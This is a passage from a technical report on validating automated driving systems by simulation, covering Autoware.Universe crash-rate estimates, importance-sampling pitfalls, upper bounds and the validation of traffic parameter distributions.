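Many of these crashes involved another driver's mistake. In the roundabouts, for example, Autoware.Universe had right of way and did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were in its path. The test also exposed software faults that nobody was looking for. When a car edged slightly into a roundabout, Autoware.Universe sometimes replanned its route and got stuck, but only if the two vehicles were in a particular position. The developers have since fixed this.

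In the separate Behavioral Competency Test, Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 situations. It avoided every collision when cars cut in, when it followed another car and when pedestrians used a crossing. When pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79% of runs. A single collision means failure, so it also failed at unprotected left turns, where only 2.6% of runs ended in a collision. These percentages cannot be used as pᵢ in the risk sum, because Liu and colleagues chose the cases to cover different levels of danger and did not weight them by how often they occur.

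Liu and colleagues state a confidence of 95% for a pass. They assume that an ADS that passes one case would also pass similar ones, and they set the probability of a hidden failure among those to zero. The 95% is therefore closer to a measure of how much of the situation the test cases cover than to a statistical confidence level.

### How stable is the result?

The group has reported a crash rate for Autoware.Universe three times:

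| Report | Laps or episodes | Crashes per mile | Human benchmark | Ratio | Situations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, March 2025 | About 6,000 | 4.16 × 10⁻³ | 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,200 | Not part of the study |
| Liu and colleagues, May 2025 | About 3,500 | 3.01 × 10⁻³ | 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 6 of 14 |
| Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | About 3,500 | 3.01 × 10⁻³ | 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 6 of 14, a different set |

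All three give the same 936 hours of running time, so they may describe the same or overlapping simulations. The May 2025 preprint excludes episodes in which the simulator or the ADS behaved abnormally, for instance by getting stuck, which might explain the drop in the number of episodes. Excluding them is questionable in a safety estimate, because a car that gets stuck in a roundabout is a hazard, and the excluded episodes may well have been more dangerous than average.

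The competency results changed much more. In the 2025 version, Autoware.Universe failed the cut-in test, with collisions in 14 of 46 cases, and passed the unprotected left turn. In the 2026 version, it passed the cut-in test and failed the left turn. Either the software or the test cases must have changed, but the crash rate is identical to three digits, which suggests that the group did not rerun the Driving Intelligence Test. An authority would want the competency results and the crash rate to come from the same version of the software.

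More than half of the drop in the ratio came from the new human benchmark. This hardly matters for Autoware.Universe, but an ADS with 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile would crash 20% less often than human drivers by the newer benchmark and 29% more often by the older one.

None of the three reports converts crashes to deaths. Liu and colleagues grade severity by the speed difference at impact, and their top category is anything above 15 mph, which includes both crashes that only dent a door and fatal ones. They list only crashes between vehicles, so the result may include little about pedestrians, who accounted for most of the deaths in the three-scenario example.

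Kalra and Paddock's US figures of 1.09 deaths per 190 reported crashes allow a crude conversion. At an average of 20 mph, Autoware.Universe would be involved in about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per hour, or 3,500 times the EU's indicative figure. The true ratio of deaths to crashes is probably lower at city speeds, but even if it were a hundred times lower, the death rate would still be 35 times the EU figure.

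### Rejecting an ADS and approving one

Rejecting a system this dangerous takes very little evidence. A driver with the human crash rate has a 0.6% chance of crashing in 2,000 miles, whereas Autoware.Universe would crash about six times, so 2,000 miles of plain simulation would have been enough, without importance sampling. Even if the traffic model were so poor that the simulated drivers made Autoware.Universe crash 100 times too often, its real crash rate would still be 10 times the human rate.

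It is much harder to show that an ADS is 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating this for crashes takes about 65 million miles. A thousandfold speedup, roughly what Feng and colleagues achieved on simulated motorways, would reduce that to 65,000 miles, which seems feasible. But if the simulated traffic is so gentle that the crash rate looks 20% lower than it is, an ADS that appears 20% safer than a human driver is actually no safer.

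The speedup may also shrink for a safer ADS. The method adds danger only where its stand-in driver, which is a model of human driving in the Driving Intelligence Test, might crash. A good ADS would avoid most of those crashes, and more of its remaining crashes might come from situations that a human would handle easily. Suppose an ADS crashes once per million miles, and a fifth of its crashes happen in situations with a criticality of zero. A test of 20,000 simulated miles would have only a 0.4% chance of including one of those crashes, so nearly every test would give a crash rate 20% too low. In the rare test that did include one, its weight would be close to 1, and the estimate would be about 50 times too high.

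## Errors that the confidence interval does not show

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong answer even when the base distribution and the simulator are both correct. Suppose that X in the X > 5 example measures how far another driver's speed is from normal, and that the ADS crashes when X is below −5 as well as when it is above 5. The true crash probability is then 5.73 × 10⁻⁷, twice the earlier value. Engineers who know only about the fast drivers would still draw X from a normal distribution centred on 5. After 570 runs they would typically report 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. After 57,000 runs the interval would narrow to about 2.8 to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and still exclude the true probability.

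More runs will not reveal the mistake, because this proposal produces a value below −5 only about once in 10²³ draws. If such a value occurred in a test of 570 runs, that crash would have a weight of at least 1.9 × 10¹⁶, and the estimate of the crash probability would exceed 30 trillion. The estimator is still unbiased because these results would raise its average to the true value, but they are too rare to be seen in practice.

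*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. Unless the number of runs grows exponentially as crashes become rarer, the estimate settles on the probability of the known region, and the error calculated from the runs stays small. The missed region can be more probable than the known one. If it began at −4 instead of −5, the estimate would be about 110 times too low.

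Automatic searches can also miss a crash region. In a test with two such regions, Arief and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution located only one. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but engineers testing real driving software do not know how many distributions they need. Some newer methods centre the sampling on the single most probable failure. According to Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, it is hard to verify that one failure dominates all others when there are many parameters, and if none does, these methods can do worse than plain simulation.

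### Finding a missed region

Once engineers know about both regions, they can easily solve the problem by drawing half of the runs from a normal distribution centred on 5 and half from one centred on −5. The table compares this with other choices.

| Proposal distribution | Typical estimate after about 600 runs | Runs for a true 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal centred on 5 | Half the true value | 10²⁵ |
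| 90% normal centred on 5, 10% base distribution P | Half the true value | 870 million |
| Half centred on 5, half on −5 | About right | 570 |
| Plain simulation | Zero | 170 million |

Mixing P into the proposal distribution is unlikely to reveal the omission. If 64 of 640 runs come from P, the chance that any of them falls below −5 is about 1 in 54,000. This defensive mixture is still useful because it never needs more than ten times as many runs as plain simulation.

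Independent restarts are better at finding the second region. Engineers run the search several times from different starting conditions and sample from a mixture of all the resulting proposals. If each search is equally likely to end in either region, all five searches in a set of five end in the same region only 1 time in 16. But if each search has only a 5% chance of finding the second region, all five miss it 77% of the time. Restarts also cannot correct a flaw that all the searches share, as with the pendulum that fell the same way in ten trials. Varying the danger score and the family of proposals, as well as the random seed, would help.

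Engineers can also reserve a sample of plain runs that they use for neither the search nor the estimate. If m such runs contain no unexpected kind of crash, the 3/m rule gives an upper limit on the combined probability of all such crashes. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million runs, but a much smaller sample can reveal near misses. In 10,000 plain runs, X would be above 3 or below −3 about 27 times, twice as often as importance sampling centred on 5 would predict. The extra cases would all have X below −3, which would show the engineers where to search next. This works only if danger builds up gradually. A camera that fails within a narrow range of sun angles might produce no near misses.

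### Small variance for the wrong reason

Very uneven weights also make estimates too low, but they are easier to detect. In the original example, crashes occur only when X is above 5. Suppose the proposal is centred on 8. In a typical test of 100 runs, the lowest X is about 5.5, whereas half of all real crashes have X below 5.13. The run with the lowest X carries about 93% of the total weight, so the effective sample size is about 1.2, which is a clear warning. The estimate is a sixth of the true value, and even the upper end of its 95% interval is about half the true value.

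Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain why such estimates are usually too low. With too few runs, the estimator in effect measures the probability of only part of the event of interest, here roughly the crashes with X above 5.5. Too few runs also make the variance estimate unreliable, because the rare runs with large weights that would increase it have not yet occurred.

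In an example adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis, a simulator draws from a million equally likely cases, one of which accounts for half of the real-world probability. That case has a weight of about 500,000, and every other case has a weight of 0.5. The correct average weight is 1. After 1,000 runs, there is a 99.9% chance that the high-weight case has not come up. If it has not, the estimated average is 0.5 and its estimated variance is zero.

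They also prove that engineers who wait for the estimated variance to fall below a fixed tolerance will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however difficult the problem is. That sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem matters more in principle than in practice. As an alternative, they suggest averaging the largest single weight's share of the total weight over repeated tests and accepting the result if the average is below, say, 1%. This check would catch the proposal centred on 8 but not the special case among a million, which they present as a counterexample to their own method.

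The effective sample size has the same limitation, since it is no lower in the two-region example than in the original one. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out that the usual formula uses only the weights, not where the samples lie. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) notes that many equally weighted copies of a single case give the maximum effective sample size. This is a concern for multilevel splitting, because a thousand final cases may all descend from one or two cases in the first batch. An authority could ask how many first-batch cases the final cases descend from.

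No check on the recorded weights can establish whether the estimate is reliable. The exact condition found by Beh and colleagues concerns the weights of crashes drawn from real traffic, including kinds the simulation has never produced. In the two-region example, half of those crashes have weights so large that a reliable estimate would take far more than 10²² runs. Engineers cannot calculate the required number of runs from a log in which every crash has X above 5.

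### Software that behaves differently each time

A simulated vehicle may crash in one run of an episode and avoid the crash when engineers repeat it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes such differences in a mobile robot partly to varying computing times and to delays in messages between programs. The simulator can also contribute. In CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, pedestrians move randomly even when the seed is the same, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of CARLA driving scenarios were potentially affected by such differences between runs.

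This randomness does not by itself bias the estimate. An episode that ends in a crash 30% of the time contributes 30% of its weight on average, which is correct. The estimate becomes biased when engineers dismiss a crash as a glitch because they cannot reproduce it. If every crash comes from an episode with this 30% crash rate, and the engineers repeat each crash once and keep only those that happen again, their estimate falls to 30% of the correct value. They should instead count the outcome of each episode's first run.

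An authority that repeats runs from their seeds can't expect every outcome to match the logged one. But it can repeat a random sample of all runs, with and without crashes. About as many should change from crash to safe as from safe to crash, because the first and second outcomes have the same distribution. If many more change from safe to crash, the log may be missing crashes.

### Stopping early and tuning to the test

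Engineers can also get a favourable result by choosing when to stop a test. If the true crash rate equals the acceptance criterion, a 95% interval should lie entirely below the criterion in 2.5% of tests. If the engineers check after each of ten equal batches and stop the first time this happens, about 10% of tests will produce such an interval. Choosing among finished tests has a similar effect. The lowest of ten independent estimates, each with a standard error of 10%, is on average about 15% too low. A manufacturer that uses independent restarts should therefore report all of them.

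The usual remedy is a sampling plan that the manufacturer gives to the authority before the test. It should fix the software version, the search procedure, the number of runs and the seeds. It should also specify which runs the engineers may discard, so that they cannot later exclude episodes in which the vehicle got stuck. A more flexible option is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the engineers check the results. Confidence sequences also need some limit on rare large weights. *PACK* (2026), a paper on protein design, describes a version that requires a known bound on the variance.

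Tuning the ADS on its test cases can make an estimate meaningless. In the original X > 5 example, the 28 most heavily weighted crashes, about a tenth of all the crashes, account for nearly half of the estimate. A developer who tuned the software to avoid only those 28 crashes would almost halve the estimated crash probability without making the vehicle any safer.

Developers should use simulated crashes to improve the software. Warner and colleagues summarised the failures they found as a few typical patterns so that developers could reproduce them and focus their repairs. But after the repairs, the evidence has to come from new runs, and the search has to start again because the repaired software may crash in scenarios that the old proposal distribution rarely samples.

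A technical service or other third party could draw the new seeds after the manufacturer has frozen the software, and keep the cases secret until the test is over. It should use the same simulator as the manufacturer. Otherwise, if the crash rate differed, nobody could tell whether the sampling or the simulator had caused the difference. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows a lane-keeping system that failed in two simulators and passed in a third on the same road.

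### Deep-PrAE

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) deals with missed regions by counting every situation as a crash unless a simulation gives grounds for calling it safe. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and the 2021 paper added more theory and experiments.

The method relies on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that making a crash scenario more extreme never makes it safe. It follows that every scenario milder than a safe one is also safe. Suppose the ADS avoids a collision when a car 20 metres ahead brakes at 6 m/s². It must then also avoid one when a car 30 metres ahead brakes at 4 m/s². A single safe run therefore clears a whole box of milder scenarios. The calculation has five steps:

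1. Simulate a first batch of episodes, using a method such as cross-entropy so that many of them crash.
2. Combine the boxes that the safe runs clear. Everything outside them is an outer approximation of the crash region, which means that it contains all the crashes and some safe scenarios.
3. Train a neural network to separate crashes from safe runs, and adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. This makes the outer approximation larger but gives it a simpler boundary.
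4. Find all the dominating points, which are the most probable scenarios in the different parts of the outer approximation, and sample from a mixture of distributions centred on them.
5. Estimate the probability of the outer approximation from the weighted draws.

The last step needs no further driving simulations, because the network classifies each draw as a crash or not. The result is an estimate of an upper bound on the crash probability, since a region that contains every crash is at least as probable as the crashes.

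If the most extreme safe runs in the two-region example are at 4.8 and −4.8, applying the assumption separately on each side of zero gives an upper bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, or 2.8 times the true value. If the engineers had simulated nothing below −2, the upper bound would be 0.023. A gap in the search therefore makes the ADS look far more dangerous than it is, whereas in ordinary importance sampling a gap makes the ADS look safer than it is.

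Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on four problems. In the test where the cross-entropy method found only one of two crash regions, the true value always lay between Deep-PrAE's lower and upper bounds. Using the boxes without a neural network also gave valid bounds, but the upper bound was up to 100 times Deep-PrAE's. With five random inputs and a failure region that surrounded the safe one, the cross-entropy method underestimated the probability even with a mixture of 75 normal distributions, while Deep-PrAE's upper bounds were valid. In a random walk of ten steps, the upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value.

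In the fourth problem, a simple driver model followed a human-driven car for one minute. The human's throttle changed randomly every four seconds, giving 15 random inputs. According to Arief and colleagues, checking whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months of plain simulation. Plain simulation produced no crashes, so the true crash probability is unknown and nobody can tell how conservative the bound was.

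The evidence for monotonicity in the car-following test was limited. Arief and colleagues plotted pairs drawn from five of the 15 inputs, which covers at most 10 of the 105 possible pairs, and describe the problem as only close to monotone. A full automated driving system is less likely to be monotone, and if its behaviour varies between runs, a single run that happens to end safely could lead the method to classify a whole region of dangerous scenarios as safe. The guarantee also requires input distributions with light tails, which excludes the Pareto distribution that Zhao and colleagues fitted to gaps between cars.

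Another problem is that a safe run's box covers less traffic as the number of parameters grows. If the parameters are independent and the run is at the 90th percentile of danger in each, the box covers 81% of ordinary traffic with two parameters but only 21% with 15. In the talk *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) listed loose bounds in high dimensions as a limitation and noted that an outer approximation may be hard to guarantee.

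### Bounds that hold for any number of runs

Ordinary confidence intervals are approximations that become accurate as the number of runs grows. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper bound for weighted runs that is valid at any fixed sample size and does not assume monotonicity:

upper bound = p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

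Here p̂ is the importance sampling estimate from n runs, V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, 1 − β is the confidence level and W is the largest possible weight. A defensive mixture keeps W finite. The last term allows for crashes that have not yet appeared in the runs.

In a test with a simulated quadrotor drone, the true failure probability was about 1.37%. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain simulation. In an adaptive cruise control test, where the failure probability was about 0.85%, the bound also converged faster than plain simulation's. These failures are tens of thousands of times more common than the crashes in the X > 5 example.

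For very rare crashes, the last term makes the bound impractical. At 95% confidence, that term is about 8.6W/n, and W is at least 1 when engineers draw some of the runs from P. Getting the bound below 10⁻⁷ would therefore take at least 86 million runs, even if none of them crashed. Plain simulation would need 30 million runs without a crash.

*PACK* explains why a better formula alone cannot provide a finite upper bound. An event with a huge weight can be so rare that the sample almost certainly misses it, so any such bound needs an assumption or separate evidence about events missing from the sample. Other recent guarantees have similar requirements. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) gives bounds that depend on how far apart the sampling and target distributions are. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) bounds the error on the condition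 that all draws fall where the weights are moderate.

Separate evidence about where the ADS is safe can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose engineers prove that no crash happens when X is below 5. If the proposal is centred on 5, no crash can then have a weight above 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and about 1,100 runs would typically give an upper bound within 30% of the true value. Without that proof, and with 10% of runs drawn from P, it would take 3 billion runs just to make the last term equally small.

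### Why an upper bound may suit approval

An authority that has to decide whether a crash rate is below a limit can compare an upper bound on the rate directly with that limit. In the two-region example, the unbiased estimate is half the true value in almost every test, whereas a valid 95% upper bound would be too low in at most 5% of tests.

A safe automated driving system (ADS) may fail if approval depends on the upper bound. If the bound is 2.5 times the true value, an ADS needs a true rate below 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour to show that it meets the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷. But this puts the burden of uncertainty on the manufacturer, which can lower the bound by simulating more scenarios near the edge of the crash region.

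An authority can also add the upper bounds for separate scenarios. With 20 scenarios, 99.75% confidence in each bound is enough for 95% confidence in the total. To show that an ADS is safer than a reference driver, the manufacturer would need an upper bound for the ADS and a lower bound for the driver. Bounds are much less useful for choosing between two versions of the software, since one version may have a higher bound only because it had fewer safe runs near its crash region.

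## Validating the distributions of traffic parameters

A 10% error in one parameter of the base distribution P can change the crash probability p almost tenfold. In the X > 5 example, the hazard X has a standard deviation of 1, and p is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. If the standard deviation in real traffic is 1.1, the threshold of 5 is 5/1.1 = 4.55 standard deviations above the mean, and p is 2.74 × 10⁻⁶, or 9.6 times as high. A 1% error in the standard deviation changes p by about 29%. Errors in the mean matter less. Moving it from 0 to 0.1 raises p by a factor of 1.7.

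Recordings of ordinary traffic would quickly reveal this error. With 1,000 cut-ins, the standard error of the standard deviation is about 2%, so a value of 1.1 would be easy to detect. But this assumes that X follows a normal distribution all the way to 5, and nearly all of the recorded cut-ins have X between −3 and 3. Two distributions can agree closely in that range and differ enormously beyond it.

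### How far p can move within a small divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real distribution R from the assumed P is

D = E_R[ln(R(x)/P(x))].

Suppose an authority knows that D is at most 10⁻⁵ and that the crash probability under P is 10⁻⁷. To find the worst case, let r be the crash probability under R. For a given r, the divergence is smallest when R multiplies the probability of every crash by the same factor, r/p, and that of every safe episode by (1−r)/(1−p). It is then

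D = r ln(r/p) + (1−r) ln((1−r)/(1−p)).

Writing r as kp and using the fact that both probabilities are tiny gives

D ≈ p (k ln k − k + 1).

With D = 10⁻⁵ and p = 10⁻⁷, the bracket must equal 100, so k ≈ 38. The real crash probability could be 38 times the estimate.

In the X > 5 example, a 0.3% error in the standard deviation produces a divergence of 10⁻⁵ and raises p by only about 8%. The worst case is much worse because R differs from P only in the probability of a crash.

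Recordings would seldom reveal it, because situations in which the ADS crashes would still come up only once in 265,000 episodes, instead of once in 10 million. A dataset would need about 800,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of containing even one, almost five times the number of closing lane changes that Zhao and colleagues had. Someone would also have to replay the situation with the ADS in the simulator to recognise it, since the human driver in the recording may well have avoided the crash. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes the general point that even extremely large datasets give noisy estimates of a crash probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶ per time step. It bases this on Fisher information, a measure of how much data reveal about an unknown number.

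Data alone therefore cannot rule out every harmful error in P. Validation has to combine data with assumptions about how traffic behaves beyond the recorded range, and test those assumptions where possible.

### Recordings from the intended roads

The recordings should cover the conditions in the ODD in the proportions in which the ADS will meet them. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines the quantity to estimate as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from those the ADS will meet in its ODD. Engineers therefore have to validate both the frequency of cut-ins and the distributions of gaps and speeds among them.

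The number of recordings can overstate how precisely a distribution is known, because cut-ins by the same driver or at the same slip road resemble one another. If 100 drivers each contribute 100 cut-ins, and cut-ins by the same driver have a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 recordings determine an average only as precisely as about 900 independent ones would. Similarly, engineers can learn little about encounter rates elsewhere in a city from fifty pedestrians crossing the road outside one school. A reasonable test is to fit the rates on some streets and days and predict the counts on others.

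*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares a set of test scenarios with real operating conditions, whose frequencies are known only as ranges because the recordings are limited. The 1,600 scenarios in its example deliberately overrepresent difficult conditions, with a weight of 1.4 for bad weather and 1.25 for night. This oversampling does no harm in a rare-event estimate, because the likelihood ratios correct for it. The comparison would be more useful if engineers applied it to the assumed traffic distribution P. An authority could then see whether the assumed share of night driving, for example, lies within the range that the recordings support.

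### Fitting the tail and testing it

Extreme value theory offers a principled way to extend P beyond the recordings. For a wide class of distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s and the shape ξ are fitted to the extreme cases only, so ordinary driving does not determine the tail. If ξ is negative, X has a maximum. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and very large values are much more common than with an exponential tail.

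The estimate depends strongly on ξ. The table shows the results for three values of ξ in the X > 5 example, using a threshold of 3 and a scale of 0.305, which matches the normal curve at the threshold.

| Shape ξ | Estimated crash probability | Compared with the true value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | One ninth |
| 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 times |
| 0.1 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 times |

The standard error of ξ is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of cases above the threshold. Estimating ξ to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 400 such cases, which requires about 300,000 recordings. A dataset the size of Liu and colleagues', with 11,701 cut-ins, would contain about 16 of them. Lowering the threshold to 2 gives 17 times as many cases, but the fitted tail must then be extrapolated further, and an exponential tail starting at 2 overestimates p by a factor of 64.

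Xu and colleagues fitted an exponential distribution to 32,104 cut-ins in Shanghai, and the estimated probability of a very short time to collision depends heavily on that choice. If the true distribution is exponential, the sample fixes its mean so precisely that the probability of a time to collision below one second has a standard error of only about 9%. A generalised Pareto distribution with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.011 would nearly triple that probability, yet a sample of this size could not statistically distinguish that shape from the exponential's shape of zero.

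Testing the fit on held-out data helps, but 16,000 held-out cut-ins can only check probabilities down to about 1 in 1,000. Engineers can learn more by testing the extrapolation on a smaller sample. With a million recorded cut-ins, they could fit the tail to 10,000 of them and find the level that the fit predicts will be exceeded once in 100,000 cases. About 10 of the other 990,000 cut-ins should exceed that level. If 40 do, the fitted tail is too light. Relative to its sample size, this test extrapolates as far as using a million cut-ins to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁷. It cannot show that the most extreme drivers behave like the slightly less extreme ones.

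### Dependence between parameters

A crash often requires two adverse conditions at once, such as a short gap and a high closing speed. Suppose the ADS crashes when the sum of two standard normal hazard variables, X and Y, exceeds 7.07. If X and Y are independent, p is again 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. A correlation of 0.21 makes the standard deviation of the sum 1.1 times as large, which raises p by the same factor of 9.6 as before. A few hundred recordings would be enough to detect this correlation.

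Dependence that appears only in extreme cases is much harder to find. Suppose instead that a crash requires both X and Y to exceed 3.4, which each does about once in 3,000 cut-ins. If X and Y are independent, both exceed 3.4 about once in 9 million cut-ins. But if 1% of the drivers with an extreme X also have an extreme Y, perhaps because they are racing, this happens 30 times as often, while the overall correlation barely changes.

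Engineers should check how often extreme values of two parameters, X and Y, occur together. Among 100,000 cut-ins, 1,000 are in the top 1% for X, and if X and Y were independent, about 10 of those would also be in the top 1% for Y. If the recordings contain 30, a model with independent parameters predicts only about a third of the joint extremes, which are the cases that matter most. Repeating the count for the top 0.5% and 0.2% would show whether the dependence gets stronger further into the tail.

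### Reactions to the ADS and changes over time

Recordings of human traffic show how people drive around other people. People may drive differently around an ADS, for example by cutting in more boldly because they expect it to brake. Liu and colleagues avoid this question in their cut-in test, where the other car keeps a constant speed and does not react to the ADS after starting to change lanes. They chose this to make physical tests easier. The test would be too harsh if a real driver would abandon the manoeuvre, and too lenient if the driver would brake after moving in.

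The best evidence would come from driving the ADS in its ODD with a safety driver. Unlike crashes, cut-ins are common enough for a small fleet to measure. At four per hour, the fleet would record about 4,000 in 1,000 hours of driving, and engineers could compare their gaps and speeds with those of cut-ins around human-driven cars. This would detect a general change in how other drivers behave around the ADS, but probably not a rare one.

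Traffic also changes after the recordings end. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) predicts that traffic density, vehicle performance and driving behaviour will change over the years. If the standard deviation in the X > 5 example rose by 0.01 a year, p would more than triple in five years. Detecting a rise of 0.01 from one year to the next takes about 40,000 recordings in each year. A manufacturer would therefore need to keep collecting traffic data after approval, and a certificate that relies on P should state the maximum age of the recordings.

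### Adding parameter uncertainty to the interval

Most published confidence intervals treat the fitted P as exact. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, measured the effect in the same X > 5 example. They estimated the mean and standard deviation from a limited number of observations, and the crash probability from 10,000 importance sampling runs. They repeated the experiment 10,000 times to see how often a 95% interval contained the true crash probability.

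| Observations used to fit P | Coverage if P is treated as exact | Coverage with parameter uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 95% |

A short calculation explains these results. A small error in the mean changes p by 5.2 times that error in relative terms, and a small error in the standard deviation by 26 times. With m observations and n simulation runs, the relative variance of the estimate is therefore about

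363/m + 5.7/n.

With 10,000 recorded observations and 10,000 simulation runs, the recordings contribute a standard error of 19% and the simulation contributes 2.4%, so an interval based only on the simulation error is about eight times too narrow. Reducing the recordings' standard error to 10% would take about 36,000 observations, compared with 570 runs for the simulation.

Huang and colleagues' method for including both sources of uncertainty needs no new simulations:

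1. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the recordings, allowing repeats, and refit P to it.
2. Multiply the weight of each logged run by the ratio of the refitted distribution to the original one, and recalculate the crash probability.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

They also applied it to 12,304 real lane changes at about 30 metres per second. The interval's upper limit was roughly 1.5 times what it would have been without parameter uncertainty. Adding simulation runs narrowed the conventional interval but barely changed this one.

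The factor of 1.5 is probably too small, because the method assumes that the real distribution belongs to the chosen family. Huang and colleagues fitted an exponential distribution to the reciprocal of the gap, whereas Zhao and colleagues, an overlapping group, had used a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution for the same quantity. Resampling the data does not account for the choice of family, so engineers would have to repeat the calculation with each plausible one.

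For some parameters, there may be no data to resample. In the intersection study, the researchers varied such parameters within plausible ranges. Safety depended heavily on the probability that the ADS overlooked a hazard, but hardly at all on how long it then took to notice the hazard. Engineers can use a check like this to see where new recordings would be most useful.

### Reweighting under a rival distribution

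An authority that doubts the manufacturer's P can reweight the logged runs under its own P′. In the X > 5 example, if P′ has a standard deviation of 1.1, 570 runs with a proposal centred on 5 estimate the crash probability with an error of about 9%, slightly smaller than the error under the original P.

Reweighting fails when the rival distribution makes crashes likely in situations that the log does not contain. The ADS from the two-region example crashes when X is above 5 or below −5. Suppose the log covers only the upper region, and the authority moves the mean to −0.5 because it thinks slow drivers are more common. The real crash probability rises sixfold, to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, but the reweighted estimate falls to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ because almost all the crashes are now below −5, where the log has no data. The authority would wrongly conclude that the ADS is safer under its distribution.

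Reweighting logged runs becomes unreliable when there are many parameters, even if the log covers every kind of crash. If an episode uses 500 random numbers, as in the pedestrian test by Delecki and colleagues, and the authority raises the standard deviation of each by 10%, the effective sample size of a set of plain runs falls by a factor of about 80,000. Reweighting would usually work for changes to two or three parameters at a time. For anything beyond that, the manufacturer has to rerun the simulation with a proposal distribution suited to P′.

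Reweighting cannot answer some objections. If motorcycles ride between the lanes in the ODD but the simulator has no motorcycles, reweighting the simulated scenarios cannot account for them.

### Worst-case bounds

An authority could ask for the highest crash probability under any distribution close to P, instead of naming a rival distribution. Banks and insurers use this approach, called distributional robustness, for rare losses. *Environmental CVA with KL-Robust Wrong-Way Risk* (2026) starts from losses simulated as if two risks were independent and calculates how bad the losses could be if they are not. Within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst case gives each simulated loss a weight that grows exponentially with its size, so no new simulation is needed. When the only outcomes are a crash and no crash, this reduces to multiplying the weight of every crash by the same factor,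 such as the 38 derived above.

Such bounds are valid but can be nearly useless for rare crashes, because they depend far more on the allowed divergence than on the ADS's estimated crash probability. If the allowed divergence is 10⁻⁵, an ADS with an estimated crash probability of 10⁻⁷ gets an upper bound of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, and one with an estimate 100 times lower still gets 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

Other measures of closeness have the same problem. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) reports that the worst case can be expressed as a shift of the original distribution. In the X > 5 example, a distance of 10⁻⁵ is enough to move every value between 4.16 and 5 up to 5, which raises p about 56-fold. *What's in a ball?* (2015) finds that even arbitrarily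 small sets defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence can contain distributions with tails so heavy that the average is infinite.

*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) proposes a remedy for overly pessimistic bounds on tail risk. The method fits the tail at a level where data are still plentiful, extrapolates using extreme value theory, and allows only distributions whose tails are no heavier than the fitted one. On Danish fire insurance losses and stock returns, the resulting bounds were much less pessimistic than the standard ones without understating the risk. Applied to traffic, the bound would depend on the accuracy of the fitted tail, which would still have to be validated.

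It is also unclear how an authority should choose the allowed divergence. If a two-parameter curve is the right one, fitting it to m observations leaves an average divergence of about 1/m, so 100,000 recordings would justify allowing 10⁻⁵. But then the error in p is only a few per cent, and a bound 38 times higher is far too conservative. If the curve is wrong, m is a poor guide to the divergence. It is probably more practical to agree on a list of specific alternatives, such as heavier tails, stronger dependence and bolder drivers, and require the ADS to meet its acceptance criterion under all of them.

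### The Michigan calibration

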